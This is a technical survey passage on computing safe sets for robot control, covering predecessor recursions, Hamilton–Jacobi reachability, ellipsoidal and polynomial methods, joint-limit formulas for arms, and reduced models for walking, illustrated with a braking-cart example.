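To see this, suppose the inequality for k is p + kv ≤ k²/2, and require the next state to satisfy it. Then p⁺ + kv⁺ = p + (k + 1)v + (k + 1/2)u must be at most k²/2. Full braking, u = −1, makes the left-hand side smallest and gives p + (k + 1)v ≤ (k + 1)²/2. A cart that brakes fully for k seconds ends up at p + kv − k²/2, and the inequality requires that this position is not past the wall.

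If the speed limit is 3 m/s, the procedure ends after three steps. Inequality k + 1 is stricter than inequality k only at speeds above k + 1/2 m/s, so the fourth inequality would remove more states only above 3.5 m/s. The resulting set is given by p ≤ 0, v ≤ 3, p + v ≤ 1/2, p + 2v ≤ 2 and p + 3v ≤ 4.5. At 3 m/s it requires a distance of 4.5 m, as before. Without a speed limit, every step removes more high-speed states, so the procedure never ends.

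If a push can cause an acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s², the inequalities become p + kv ≤ 0.4k². With the same speed limit, the procedure then takes four steps, and the smallest safe distance at 3 m/s is 5.6 m.

Limiting every variable does not guarantee that the recursion stops. In Rungger and Tabuada's example, the constraint set is a triangle whose lower edge requires the second state variable to be at least 26. The first step raises this bound to 26 1/3, the second raises it to 26 4/9, and later steps bring it closer to 26.5 without reaching it. Rungger and Tabuada list conditions under which the recursion does stop, for example when there are no disturbances and the constraint sets are boxes, or unions of boxes, in suitable coordinates. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) identifies the lack of a guarantee that the recursion stops as the main difficulty for linear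 systems. For nonlinear systems, it adds the difficulty of computing the image of a set under a nonlinear map.

### What the sampled model leaves out

The five inequalities above are correct for the model but slightly too permissive for a real cart. In the model, a cart that starts 3 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2.5 m/s under full braking, is at p = −1 after one second, at 0 after two, and at 0 again after three, so it obeys the limit at every sample. But after two seconds it is still moving forward at 0.5 m/s, and half a second later it would be 12.5 cm beyond the wall.

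Mitchell and colleagues' algorithm for this problem treats the held action as extra state variables that stay constant during the period. For each action, it finds the states from which holding that action keeps the robot within the set throughout the period, whatever the disturbance. The predecessor set is the union of these sets over all actions. The extra variables need not add much computation, because they stay constant and a coarse sample of actions is enough.

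A safety margin is enough to keep the cart within its limit between samples. The acceleration is constant over each one-second period and at most 1 m/s² in magnitude, so the position between two samples can rise above the straight line joining the sampled positions by at most 1/8 m. Computing the set for p ≤ −1/8 instead of p ≤ 0 therefore ensures that every action the set permits keeps p ≤ 0 between samples. The margin is proportional to the square of the sampling period, so at ten samples a second it is 1.25 mm.

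### Stopping early, and working from the inside

Stopping the recursion before it finishes can leave unsafe states in the set. For the cart, the set after one step still contains the state p = −3, v = 3. Full braking takes the cart to p = −0.5 with v = 2, which is within the limit, and then to p = 1, which is past the wall. A safety filter built from this set would allow the initial state, but one second later no action would lead back into the set.

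The recursion starts with the whole constraint set and removes only states from which a violation is unavoidable, so every intermediate set is an outer approximation of the viability kernel. No controller can keep the robot within the constraints from a state outside one of these sets, and if one of them is empty, this holds for every state. But Rungger and Tabuada point out that these sets are in general not controlled invariant, so a designer cannot derive a safe controller from them, however close to the kernel they are.

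The same recursion produces usable sets if it starts with a small controlled invariant set, R₀, instead. From each state in R₀, some action keeps the robot in R₀, so R₀ is part of its own predecessor set and the next set, R₁, contains R₀. Every state in R₁ has an action that leads into R₀, and therefore into R₁, so R₁ is also controlled invariant. The same argument applies to each later set, so the program can stop at any time and its latest set will be controlled invariant.

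For the cart, R₀ can be the set of all states in which it is at rest with p ≤ 0. One step adds the states from which it can stop within a second. For a cart approaching at up to 1 m/s, these are the states with p ≤ −v/2. Each further step raises the highest approach speed in the set by 1 m/s, so after three steps the set includes a cart approaching at 3 m/s from 4.5 m away from the wall. Such methods can miss part of the kernel, because they find only states from which the robot can reach the starting set. The circling point from the grid example never comes to rest, so a recursion that starts with resting states would not find it. For linear systems without disturbances, Rungger and Tabuada cite conditions under which the sets grown from a single resting state fill the whole kernel in the limit.

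Another way to obtain an inner approximation is to start from an outer one and impose a stricter condition than necessary at each step. The recursion keeps a state only if some action leads into a copy of the current set shrunk by a contraction factor λ slightly below 1. If the constraint set contains a convex region around the origin that the robot can contract in this way, the recursion reaches a controlled invariant set after finitely many steps. For the cart, the origin would have to be a resting position some distance from the wall.

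Rungger and Tabuada replace the factor with a fictitious extra disturbance of size ρ, which removes the need for such a region. They stop when the current set Rᵢ lies within ρ of the next set Rᵢ₊₁. Each state in Rᵢ₊₁ has an action that puts the next state at least ρ inside the boundary of Rᵢ. Since Rᵢ extends at most ρ beyond Rᵢ₊₁, the next state is also in Rᵢ₊₁. This inference is valid for convex sets. Rungger and Tabuada also state the result for sets with holes, such as free space among obstacles, but the inference can fail there, so a designer should run the one-step test on the final set.

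They also tested an outer version, which lets the robot exceed its limits by a small known amount. The test used a rotorcraft with two positions and two velocities among up to ten obstacles. The program ran in MATLAB with the free Multi-Parametric Toolbox on one processor core. In the worst case, the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it did not in their runs, one of which finished after three steps. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) addresses this growth by giving a condition under which the convex hull of several successive sets is controlled invariant. A program can describe this hull with linear equations and inequalities.

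### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Many robots turn, tilt or fly, and their dynamics are nonlinear. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles these by computing a number for each state instead of a list of faces. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest violation, counted as negative once the robot has broken a limit. The safety value function V(x) is the lowest value ℓ ever reaches starting from x, when the robot acts to maximize this minimum and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The kernel is the set of states where V is not negative, though some authors exclude the states where V is exactly zero.

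For the cart, ℓ = d. When it approaches the wall, V = d − v²/2, which is its distance from the wall after full braking. At 4 m and 3 m/s, V = −0.5, because the cart would need another half metre to stop. When it stands still or moves away, V = d.

To compute V, a program starts with a horizon of zero, where V(0, x) = ℓ(x), and extends the horizon τ according to

∂V/∂τ = min{0, maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)}.

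In this equation f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. The robot picks the action that makes this rate as high as possible, and the disturbance then makes it as low as possible. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on the method, explain that this order gives the disturbance an advantage, since it can respond instantly to the robot's action. A real gust of wind does not respond to the robot, but it could happen to be the worst one for the chosen action.

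The minimum with zero ensures that V never rises as the horizon grows. Without it, V would record only whether the robot is in violation at the end of the horizon, so a drone that had already flown through a thin pillar would count as safe. Bansal and colleagues define the backward reachable set as the states from which a violation can be forced at exactly the final time, and the backward reachable tube as the states from which one can be forced at any time up to then. A safety guarantee needs the tube, and the kernel is the set of states outside it.

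The equation can be checked by hand for the cart with a push of up to 0.2 m/s². When the cart approaches the wall, its value function is V = d − v²/1.6, with slope 1 in d and −v/0.8 in v. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate u + w, so the product of the slope and the rates of change is −v − (v/0.8)(u + w). The robot's best action is u = −1 and the worst push is w = 0.2, which gives −v + v = 0, so V no longer changes, as it should at the end of the computation. The slope also gives the emergency action. Here V falls as the speed rises, so the robot should brake as hard as it can.

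Stopping the computation early is unsafe, as it is with polyhedra. If nothing pushes the cart and it is still moving towards the wall after τ seconds of braking, the value is d − vτ + τ²/2. Requiring this to be at least zero gives the inequality from step k with k = τ. A tube computed for a two-second horizon guarantees only two seconds of safety, so the program has to continue until V stops changing to give a permanent guarantee.

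Except in simple cases like these, nobody can solve the equation by hand, so programs store V at the points of a grid. They estimate the slopes from neighbouring points and extend the horizon in small steps. The memory needed for one copy of V, with 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per point, is:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
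| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

A coarser grid takes less memory. With 25 points per axis, six variables need only about 1 GB, but the points are four times as far apart. As the grid gets finer, computing time grows faster than memory, because each step in τ must be short enough that the state moves by less than about one cell. Halving the spacing also doubles the number of steps, so it multiplies the work by 16 for three variables and by 32 for four.

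### Toolboxes and run times

The oldest toolbox still in common use is ToolboxLS, which is written in MATLAB and usually used with an add-on called helperOC. BEACLS is a C++ version that can use a graphics processor (GPU). Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, present a library that compiles a Python description of the robot into fast parallel code. It uses less memory than ToolboxLS because it updates each grid point directly instead of storing every intermediate quantity for the whole grid. They consider six variables the practical limit on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Researchers at Stanford maintain hj_reachability, a Python library that runs on GPUs. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, used it as the reference for a faster GPU program for two to four variables.

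The developers of the newer programs reported these times, with the number of grid points per axis in brackets:

| Program | Hardware | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolboxLS | desktop processor | 3.8 s (100) | 196 s (60) | 223 s (40) | not possible |
| OptimizedDP | same processor | 0.56 s (100) | 19 s (60) | 7 s (40) | 24 hours (25) |
| hj_reachability | workstation GPU | 0.80 s (101) | 3.9 s (51) | – | – |
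| Weekly and Bayen | same GPU | 0.10 s (101) | 0.22 s (51) | – | – |

The first two rows can be compared with each other, and so can the last two, but the two pairs use different numerical schemes. The times depend on the robot and the horizon as well as the grid. The five-variable grid has eight times as many points as the four-variable grid but took less time. The 7 s figure for five variables is uncertain, because Bui and colleagues give 0.72 s for the same grid in another comparison. The six-variable problem was an underwater vehicle following a planned path through waves.

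Weekly and Bayen's program solves the three-variable problem in 9 ms on a coarser grid of 51 points per axis. The problem is a standard test in which one vehicle tries to come within 5 m of another, here with a horizon of 2 s. The program takes 29 ms on a small computer of the kind that robots carry. At this speed, a robot could compute a new set whenever its model changes, for example when it detects that the floor is wet and its brakes are weaker. The new set could not help a cart that was already too close to the wall. Weekly and Bayen leave testing a safety filter that recomputes its set in this way to future work.

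### How far to trust a grid solution

A grid solution converges to the true value function as the grid becomes finer, but on any given grid it may misclassify some states in either direction. Weekly and Bayen's comparison indicates the size of these errors. On the three-variable problem, the numbers of unsafe cells found by their program and hj_reachability differed by 4 out of about 11,200. On the four-variable problem with default settings, their program found about 7 per cent fewer unsafe cells than hj_reachability. Most of the difference came from how each program estimates V beyond the edge of the grid, and the rest from how strongly it smooths the solution. With the same choices in both programs, the difference fell below 1 per cent. A designer should therefore make the grid larger than the region of interest, vary these settings, and treat states near the edge of the computed set as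 unsafe.

*Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) avoids the problem with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges and rounds outwards so that the true result always lies inside. The program divides the state space into boxes. If it finds an action that provably takes every state in a box into the known safe region without breaking a limit on the way, it adds the box to the inner approximation. If every choice of actions provably takes the box into the region already known to be lost, it removes the box from the outer approximation. It then splits the remaining boxes and tries again.

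They applied the interval method to a car on a hilly track 12 m long with a cliff at each end. The car can accelerate by at most 2 m/s² in either direction, which is too little to climb the steeper slopes from rest. The program first found small elliptical safe regions around several resting positions at the tops and bottoms of the hills, which took 10 seconds on a laptop. Growing them into nearly the whole kernel, at a resolution of 0.1, took 1 hour and 23 minutes. Weekly and Bayen's program solves two-variable problems in 7 to 14 ms, although on much faster hardware and without a proof for each box. The interval method as published assumes no disturbances, and its software handles only two variables.

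### Ellipsoids

Designers who can accept a smaller set can avoid grids by choosing a simple shape in advance, such as an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid centred on a resting state is the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. For n state variables, P has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 21 for six variables and 78 for twelve.

In continuous time, the state stays in the ellipsoid if, at every point on its surface, the motion does not point outwards. Suppose that the dynamics are ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ew, that the disturbance w has length at most 1, and that the controller is u = Kx. The requirement is then that xᵀP((A + BK)x + Ew) ≤ 0 for every x on the surface and every allowed w. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, use a standard argument to replace these infinitely many conditions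 with a single one. They look for a number λ > 0 such that

2xᵀP((A + BK)x + Ew) ≤ λ(wᵀw − xᵀPx)

for all x and w whatsoever. On the surface xᵀPx = 1, and wᵀw is at most 1, so the right-hand side is not positive there and the requirement holds.

The unknowns P and K still appear multiplied together. Writing Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ turns the condition into the requirement that the matrix

[ AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + λQ, E ; Eᵀ, −λI ]

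has no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed λ, its entries are linear in Q and Y. This makes it a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint for which standard software reliably finds the best solution. The limits on states and actions become further inequalities of the same type. The program then maximises the size of the ellipsoid and returns the controller K = YQ⁻¹ along with it.

For the cart, let z be its position relative to a point 5 m from the wall. The ellipse z²/25 + v²/5 ≤ 1 is invariant under the controller u = −z/5, which acts like a spring and never exceeds 1 m/s² inside the ellipse. At 5 m from the wall, the ellipse allows speeds up to 2.2 m/s, while the kernel allows 3.2 m/s. The ellipse also excludes a cart standing safely 12 m from the wall. Tilted ellipses can be somewhat larger, but no ellipse can match the kernel, because the kernel extends indefinitely away from the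 wall.

A proof for continuous control may not cover a digital controller. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* notes that checking the direction of motion on the boundary is not enough in discrete time, because the state moves in jumps. If the cart's controller applies the same rule u = −z/5 but updates u only once a second, the oscillation grows. A cart that starts at rest 10 m from the wall, on the edge of the ellipse, hits the wall in the sixth second.

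Ellipsoids suit linear dynamics, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the computation their own ellipsoidal method needs grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Pordal and colleagues extended the approach to the rotation of a quadrotor, whose equations of motion are nonlinear. They derived an exact bound on how far the nonlinear part can deviate from a linear approximation and added it to the matrix inequality, so the resulting ellipsoid is safe for the nonlinear equations too. The bound depends only on the largest rotation angle allowed, and a larger angle means the controller has to withstand a larger deviation. In their simulations, the filter kept the angle within its limit even when the position controller above it issued extreme commands.

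### Polynomials

The set can have a more complicated shape if it is defined as the states where b(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomial b. The designer has to prove that this set lies within the limits and that some controller keeps b from falling below zero. Both proofs require showing that a polynomial is never negative on some region. This is very hard in general, but easy if the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, since squares are never negative. Finding such a sum again means solving linear matrix inequalities.

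For the cart, let b be the spare distance d − v²/2. Full braking keeps b constant, so it keeps the cart in the set of states where b ≥ 0. This set lies within the limit because d = b + v²/2, so d ≥ 0 whenever b ≥ 0. The set contains every state in the kernel in which the cart is approaching the wall, but leaves out some in which the cart is close to the wall and moving away fast.

*Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) poses the problem of finding the largest controlled invariant set when the dynamics are polynomial and polynomial inequalities describe the limits on states and actions. It covers both discrete and continuous time. Many robots do not fit this description directly because their equations contain sines and cosines of joint angles. A designer can replace the sine and cosine of each angle with variables s and c that satisfy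 s² + c² = 1, which adds one state variable per angle.

The degree of the polynomial determines how accurate the set is and how much computation it takes. To test whether a polynomial of degree 6 is a sum of squares, the software needs a matrix with 84 rows for six variables and 455 rows for twelve. This is far less than a grid would need, but the work rises steeply with the size of the matrix. Searching for b and the controller at the same time also makes the unknowns multiply each other, and the substitution that solves this for ellipsoids does not work for general polynomials. Designers usually alternate between fixing one and improving the other, which may produce a set much smaller than the best one. The set is still safe if the sums of squares are exact, but the software finds them only up to rounding errors, so a proof requires checking the final identities in exact arithmetic.

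## Provable approximations for robots with many joints

An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 100 points per axis would have 10²⁸ points, and even ten points per axis would take up 400 terabytes. Instead of computing the full viability kernel, designers of such arms therefore look for a smaller set that they can prove is controlled invariant. To make the proof manageable, they assume, for example, that the robot's parts barely affect one another, that its dynamics are linear, or that a much simpler model describes it closely enough, and the guarantee may not hold if the assumption is wrong.

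### Which errors are acceptable

Leaving viable states out of an approximation restricts the robot's movement somewhat, but including non-viable states can invalidate the guarantee that the robot always has a safe action.

In *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, Kalisiak and van de Panne used an approximate set that could exclude viable states and include nonviable ones. They labelled a large sample of states as viable or not, then gave every other state the label of its nearest neighbour in the sample. Their program used the set to override a driver who was about to steer a simulated car off the track. Excluding viable states only made the program more cautious, but including nonviable ones could let the car enter undetected a state from which it was bound to leave the track. The program could then only choose the action that seemed to minimise the car's time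 outside the set. Kalisiak and van de Panne suggested shrinking the set by a small percentage but had not tried it.

A set that lies inside the kernel may still not be controlled invariant. Suppose the cart's top speed is 3 m/s and a designer requires it to stay at least two seconds from the wall, so that d ≥ 2v. At 3 m/s this rule requires 6 m, although 4.5 m would be enough to stop. If the cart is exactly 6 m away at that speed and brakes fully for one second, it will be 3.5 m away and moving at 2 m/s, where the rule requires 4 m. No action keeps the cart in the set, so a safety filter built on this rule would have no action to permit, even though the cart can still stop in time. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the same rule does define a controlled invariant set. A designer who has shrunk, simplified or rounded a set should therefore run the one-step test on the result.

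### Splitting the robot into parts

The method that takes the least computation for many variables is to divide them into groups and compute a set for each group. The result is exact if the groups share no variables, actions or limits. For example, suppose a machine moves a tool along two perpendicular rails, with a separate motor for each rail and a rectangular working area. A state is viable exactly when the tool's position and speed along each rail are viable for that rail alone, so two grids of 10,000 points can replace one grid of 100 million.

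With an obstacle in the working area, whether a position on one rail is safe can depend on the position on the other. The tool hits a rectangular obstacle only if both of its coordinates are within the obstacle's ranges at the same time. If one coordinate can stay out of its range forever, the tool is safe whatever the other does. The states in which at least one coordinate can stay out forever form a controlled invariant set, because they are the union of two controlled invariant sets, one for each coordinate. This set leaves out every state in which the tool can avoid the obstacle only through timing, for example by crossing in front of it before the second coordinate comes into range.

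If the parts push on each other, a designer can treat each part's influence on its neighbours as a disturbance and compute a robust set for every part. The bound on these disturbances has to hold whenever all the parts are in their sets. If they are all in their sets now, every influence stays within its bound during the next step, so each part has an action that keeps it in its own set. The same argument applies at every later step. This method is conservative because each calculation assumes the neighbours always push in the worst direction. If the neighbours can push harder than a joint can brake, the method finds no safe moving state for that joint.

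Some systems need no grid because one can rank their states from better to worse. A system is order-preserving, or monotone, if a worse state and a larger input always lead to a worse state. For the cart, a state is worse if the cart is nearer the wall or approaching it faster. Full braking is always the best action and a forward push is always the worst disturbance, so simulating the two together from a given state shows whether that state is viable.

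Hafner and Del Vecchio used this property to keep vehicles from colliding at junctions. Suppose two cars approach a junction on crossing roads, both at 5 m/s, and each can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s every second. The shared area is 4 m long on each road. Car A is 10 m from it and car B is 12 m from it. Neither can stop in time, since stopping takes 12.5 m. But the state is viable, because if A accelerates and B brakes, A leaves the shared area after 2.3 seconds and B enters it after 4.

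If this test had failed, the only other test needed would be the reverse, with A braking and B accelerating. To avoid a collision, one car must leave the intersection before the other enters, and the gap between them is longest when the first car accelerates fully and the second brakes fully. Two simulated trajectories are therefore enough to determine whether a collision can be avoided, even though the problem has four state variables. This reasoning holds only if the cars stay on their roads and never reverse. With three or more cars, the number of possible orders grows factorially, and a car in the middle must arrive late enough to follow one car and leave early enough to precede another, so testing only full acceleration and full braking is no longer enough. The method is even harder to apply to a robot arm, because accelerating one joint can push another in either direction, depending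 on the arm's posture.

### Shapes that stay manageable in many dimensions

For linear dynamics, a program can run the predecessor recursion on shapes that take few numbers to describe. *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) uses ellipsoids. At each step, the program finds an ellipsoid of states from which the robot can reach the current set, and intersects it with the constraint set, which is also an ellipsoid. The intersection is generally not an ellipsoid, so the program replaces it with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. It repeats the calculation for several starting directions and takes the union of the results.

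The program always rounds the set inwards, so from any state in the result the system can stay within the limits up to the chosen horizon, but the rounding errors add up. In a test on the cart's dynamics with ellipsoidal limits and a one-second horizon, the result missed viable states making up 8.7 per cent of a comparison grid with 13 steps, and 2.4 per cent with 377. With more steps the program rounds more often, but each step changes the set so little that the total loss falls.

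Their larger examples came from aviation and medicine. For a model of a Boeing 747 with four state variables, computing with ellipsoids took about 10 minutes, while a grid with 45 points per axis took 5.4 hours. The medical example, a system that gives a patient a muscle relaxant during surgery, has seven variables, one of which is a constant target value. The program took 986 seconds to find states from which the drug's effect can stay within its limits for a 30-minute operation, divided into 90 steps of 20 seconds. Half of the 30 starting directions led to an empty set.

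A 30-minute guarantee is enough for an operation that ends within 30 minutes. If the robot has to stay safe indefinitely, the recursion must, as with polyhedra, start from a small controlled invariant set instead of the constraint set. The union of all the ellipsoids is then controlled invariant.

*A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability* (Mitchell, 2015) compares ellipsoids, grids and a method based on support vectors. A support vector is the point where a convex set extends furthest in a given direction. This method finds many such points by convex optimisation, and the polyhedron they span lies inside the set. In the table, d is the number of state variables, n the number of grid points per axis, and k the number of ellipsoids or support vectors.

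| | Grid | Ellipsoids | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | nonlinear | linear | linear |
| Work grows at least as, or roughly as | nᵈ | kd³ | kd² |
| Accuracy | excellent | fair | good |
| Result certain to lie inside the kernel | no | yes | yes |
| Allows for disturbances | yes | yes | no |
| Provides a controller | yes | yes | no |
| Largest example reported | – | quadrotor, 12 variables | heat flow, 20 variables |

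The growth rates for ellipsoids and support vectors are estimates from experiments. Mitchell preferred to continue with ellipsoids despite their lower accuracy, because a robot needs both a controller and protection against disturbances.

Zonotopes are another convenient shape. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can reach by adding between −1 and +1 times each generator to the centre. A program applies linear dynamics by multiplying the centre and the generators by a matrix, and it adds a disturbance by appending another generator to the list. But the intersection of a zonotope with the constraint set is usually not a zonotope. Kaynama and colleagues mention this kind of difficulty as an obstacle to using such shapes in their recursion.

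A designer can avoid intersections by looking directly for a zonotope that the dynamics map into itself. Suppose the cart makes one decision per second and a push of up to 0.2 m/s² disturbs it. The zonotope is centred on a resting position and has generators (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.2), with position in metres and speed in m/s. Each state in it is ζ₁ times the first generator plus ζ₂ times the second, with ζ₁ and ζ₂ between −1 and 1. The controller applies the acceleration u = 0.2ζ₁ − 0.4ζ₂, which never exceeds 0.6 m/s². After one second, the state is ζ₂ times the first generator plus a multiple of the second that depends only on the push and lies between −1 and 1, so it is still in the zonotope. The cart therefore stays within 0.2 m of its resting position at every sample, and a small extra margin covers the motion between samples.

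For a fixed number of generators, the conditions on the generators and the controller's coefficients are linear, so standard software can find both at once, even with many variables. The resulting set can be far smaller than the kernel. For example, the zonotope above includes no state in which the cart moves faster than 0.4 m/s.

Anevlavis, Tabuada and colleagues avoid both the recursion and the projection onto the state variables by using implicit sets, which describe a state together with a list of future actions. For the cart, the list contains N accelerations, each between −1 and 1 m/s², that must bring the cart to rest without putting it past the wall at any sample. These conditions are linear inequalities in the state and the accelerations, so one can write them all down at once. The states for which a suitable list exists form a controlled invariant set, because after the first action,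 the rest of the list with a zero added at the end works for the next state.

A program checks whether a state belongs to the set by solving a linear optimisation problem, without calculating the set's faces, whose number can grow very quickly with the number of variables. For seven independent joints and lists of three actions, the problem has 14 state variables and 21 actions. In the more general form, the list of actions may end in a repeating cycle instead of rest. Short lists give small sets. With N = 3, for example, the cart's set excludes states with an approach speed above 3 m/s, because the cart could not brake to a stop in three seconds.

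### The limits of a single joint

Manufacturers often specify an arm's limits separately for each joint, as a range of angles, a top speed and a maximum acceleration. If each joint can use its full acceleration regardless of what the others are doing, the joints can be analysed separately with no loss of accuracy. Each joint then resembles the cart with a wall on either side, and a formula gives its kernel, so a seven-joint arm needs only seven short calculations.

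Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, derive the formula for a joint with disturbances. Let q be the angle, q̇ its speed, a the maximum acceleration, and w the largest disturbance, measured as an acceleration. A state within the angle and speed limits is viable if

−√(2(a − w)(q − q_min)) ≤ q̇ ≤ √(2(a − w)(q_max − q)).

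This is the same as the cart's stopping distance, except that the disturbance weakens the brakes. The disturbance can represent model errors, delays or noisy sensors. If the controller multiplies an error in the angle by k_p and an error in the speed by k_d, the bound on the disturbance is w = k_p·w_q + k_d·w_v, where w_q and w_v are the largest measurement errors in angle and speed. Zanolli and Del Prete used gains of about 1,000 and 63 for a simulated arm. With those gains, errors of 0.001 rad and 0.01 rad/s give w = 1.6 rad/s².

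The controller uses the kernel to limit the next action by finding the largest acceleration that leaves the joint viable at the end of the control period. Suppose a joint has a maximum acceleration of 10 rad/s² and a top speed of 5 rad/s. It is 0.5 rad from its upper limit and moving towards it at 2.5 rad/s, and the controller updates its command every 0.1 s.

| Rule | Acceleration that it permits |
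|---|---|
| The next angle and speed must be within the limits | up to +10 rad/s² |
| The next state must be viable, without disturbances | at most −2.2 rad/s² |
| The next state must be viable, with disturbances of up to 3.3 rad/s² | at most −9.1 rad/s² |

The first rule lets the joint accelerate fully. A tenth of a second later, the joint is moving at 3.5 rad/s and is 0.2 rad from the limit, but it needs 0.61 rad to stop. The rule would then require a deceleration of 30 rad/s², three times what the joint can deliver. With the disturbance included, as in the third rule, the joint is still viable but has to brake almost as hard as it can.

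The formula holds only under a few conditions, because a digital controller holds each command for a full period. If a joint comes to rest at its upper limit partway through a period, it keeps accelerating away from that limit until the period ends. It then needs enough room to stop before the lower limit. For the values in the table, the joint must have a range of at least 0.2 rad and a top speed of at least 1.33 rad/s. Zanolli and Del Prete also assume that the disturbance is at most a third of the maximum acceleration.

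A simulation compared the three rules on a Baxter arm with six joints. It commanded the first joint to a position 0.5 rad beyond its limit and applied the largest allowed disturbance throughout. The first and second rules broke both the speed limit and the position limit, although the second overshot the position limit by less. The third stayed within all the limits, but the commanded acceleration oscillated more strongly when the joint was close to the edge of its range.

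In *Ensuring Viability*, Zhang and Kikuuwe trace such oscillations to states from which the joint cannot come to rest at the next sample without passing its limit. They remove these states by moving the edge of the set inwards by T²a/8, where T is the control period. For a = 10 rad/s², this is 0.0125 rad at a period of 0.1 s and about a millionth of a radian at 1 ms. The smaller set is still controlled invariant, and the loss of movement is negligible at the control rates of most arms. Ready-made code exists for limits of this kind, such as the function in the control library tsid that computes each joint's acceleration limits from viability.

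### Joints that share their torque

The acceleration that a motor's torque produces depends on the whole arm, so the formula for a single joint can overestimate how hard the arm can brake. Consider a horizontal arm with two links, each 1 m long with a 1 kg mass at its end, and with the elbow at a right angle. If we ignore changes in posture and the forces that grow with speed, giving the joints accelerations a₁ and a₂ takes a torque of 3a₁ + a₂ from the shoulder motor and a₁ + a₂ from the elbow motor. Suppose the shoulder motor can supply at most 6 newton metres and the elbow motor at most 2.

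Either joint can then brake at 2 rad/s² while the other keeps its speed. With this value, the formula for each joint gives a stopping distance of 0.25 rad at 1 rad/s. If both joints are 0.25 rad from their upper limits and moving towards them at 1 rad/s, each state is viable according to its own formula, but one of the joints will overshoot. The elbow torque equals a₁ + a₂, so the sum of the two angles cannot decelerate faster than 2 rad/s². The sum is growing at 2 rad/s and will grow by at least 1 rad before it stops, but the limits leave only 0.5 rad.

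The guarantee holds again if the designer chooses acceleration limits that the motors can meet in every combination. In this posture, a limit of 1 rad/s² for each joint is low enough, because the torques then never exceed 4 and 2 newton metres. But the stopping distances double to 0.5 rad, even when only one joint is moving and could brake harder. On a real arm, the motors must be able to meet the limits in every posture and at every speed, with enough torque left to hold the arm up against gravity.

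Users of placo, a robot-control library, can set a safe acceleration limit for each joint or keep the default of 1 (*Joint, velocity and torque limits*). A user who keeps the default has not checked whether the arm can deliver that acceleration. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) similarly uses a fixed acceleration limit for each joint to define the viable states for a controller that commands torques directly, and assumes that the arm starts in one of them. Del Prete had extended the single-joint bounds to torque control in *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators*, but Zanolli and Del Prete still describe approximating kernels with state-dependent limits as an open problem.

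For an arm with torque limits whose motors can hold it still in every posture, La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) prove in *VBOC* that if a state is viable, so is the same posture with all the joint speeds reduced by the same factor. The arm can stay safe by following the original safe motion more slowly. At half speed, the accelerations and the forces that depend on speed fall to a quarter, while the torque against gravity stays the same. Each torque therefore lies between the one needed to hold the arm still and the one in the original motion, so the motors can supply it. This means that each posture and direction of movement has a single highest safe speed, and every lower speed is also safe. The proof does not cover slowing down only one of the joints. La Rocca and colleagues used this property to train a neural network to approximate the viability kernel for systems with up to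 six state variables, but they did not prove that the approximation is invariant.

Collisions between links also couple the joints, even if each one can accelerate independently. Zhang and Kikuuwe approximate the collision-free postures from the inside by linear inequalities in the joint angles, such as q₁ + q₂ ≤ 2. The arm has to slow down in time to satisfy each inequality, but the accelerations needed for different inequalities can conflict. If the arm must also satisfy q₁ − q₂ ≤ 1, for example, the first inequality may require the second joint to brake while the other requires it to speed up. They therefore use an offline optimisation to choose the parameters of an additional constraint so that, from every state that satisfies all the constraints, some allowed acceleration leads to another such state. During operation, the controller only solves a small optimisation problem with linear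 constraints at each step.

Zhang and Kikuuwe report that this works for most robots with fewer than ten joints, and for some with more joints if the constraints are simpler. Ten joints correspond to about 20 state variables, far more than a grid can handle. The method assumes stationary obstacles and constant acceleration limits, and they tested it in simulation. The linear inequalities also exclude some collision-free postures, so the arm may be unable to reach into a narrow gap even if it would fit.

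### Walking robots and other simplified models

A humanoid robot can have 30 joints, but whether it falls depends mostly on how its centre of mass moves relative to its feet. Designers therefore compute a safe set for a reduced-order model, which keeps only a few variables, and use a second controller to make the full robot follow the model.

The usual model for walking treats the robot as a mass that moves at constant height z above a point foot at position p. Gravity pulls the mass away from the foot, so its horizontal position x obeys ẍ = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/z) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The capture point is ξ = x + ẋ/ω. If the foot is at the capture point, the mass comes to rest above it. Otherwise, the distance between the foot and the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωT) in T seconds. To avoid a fall, the robot has to place its next foot close enough to the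 capture point.

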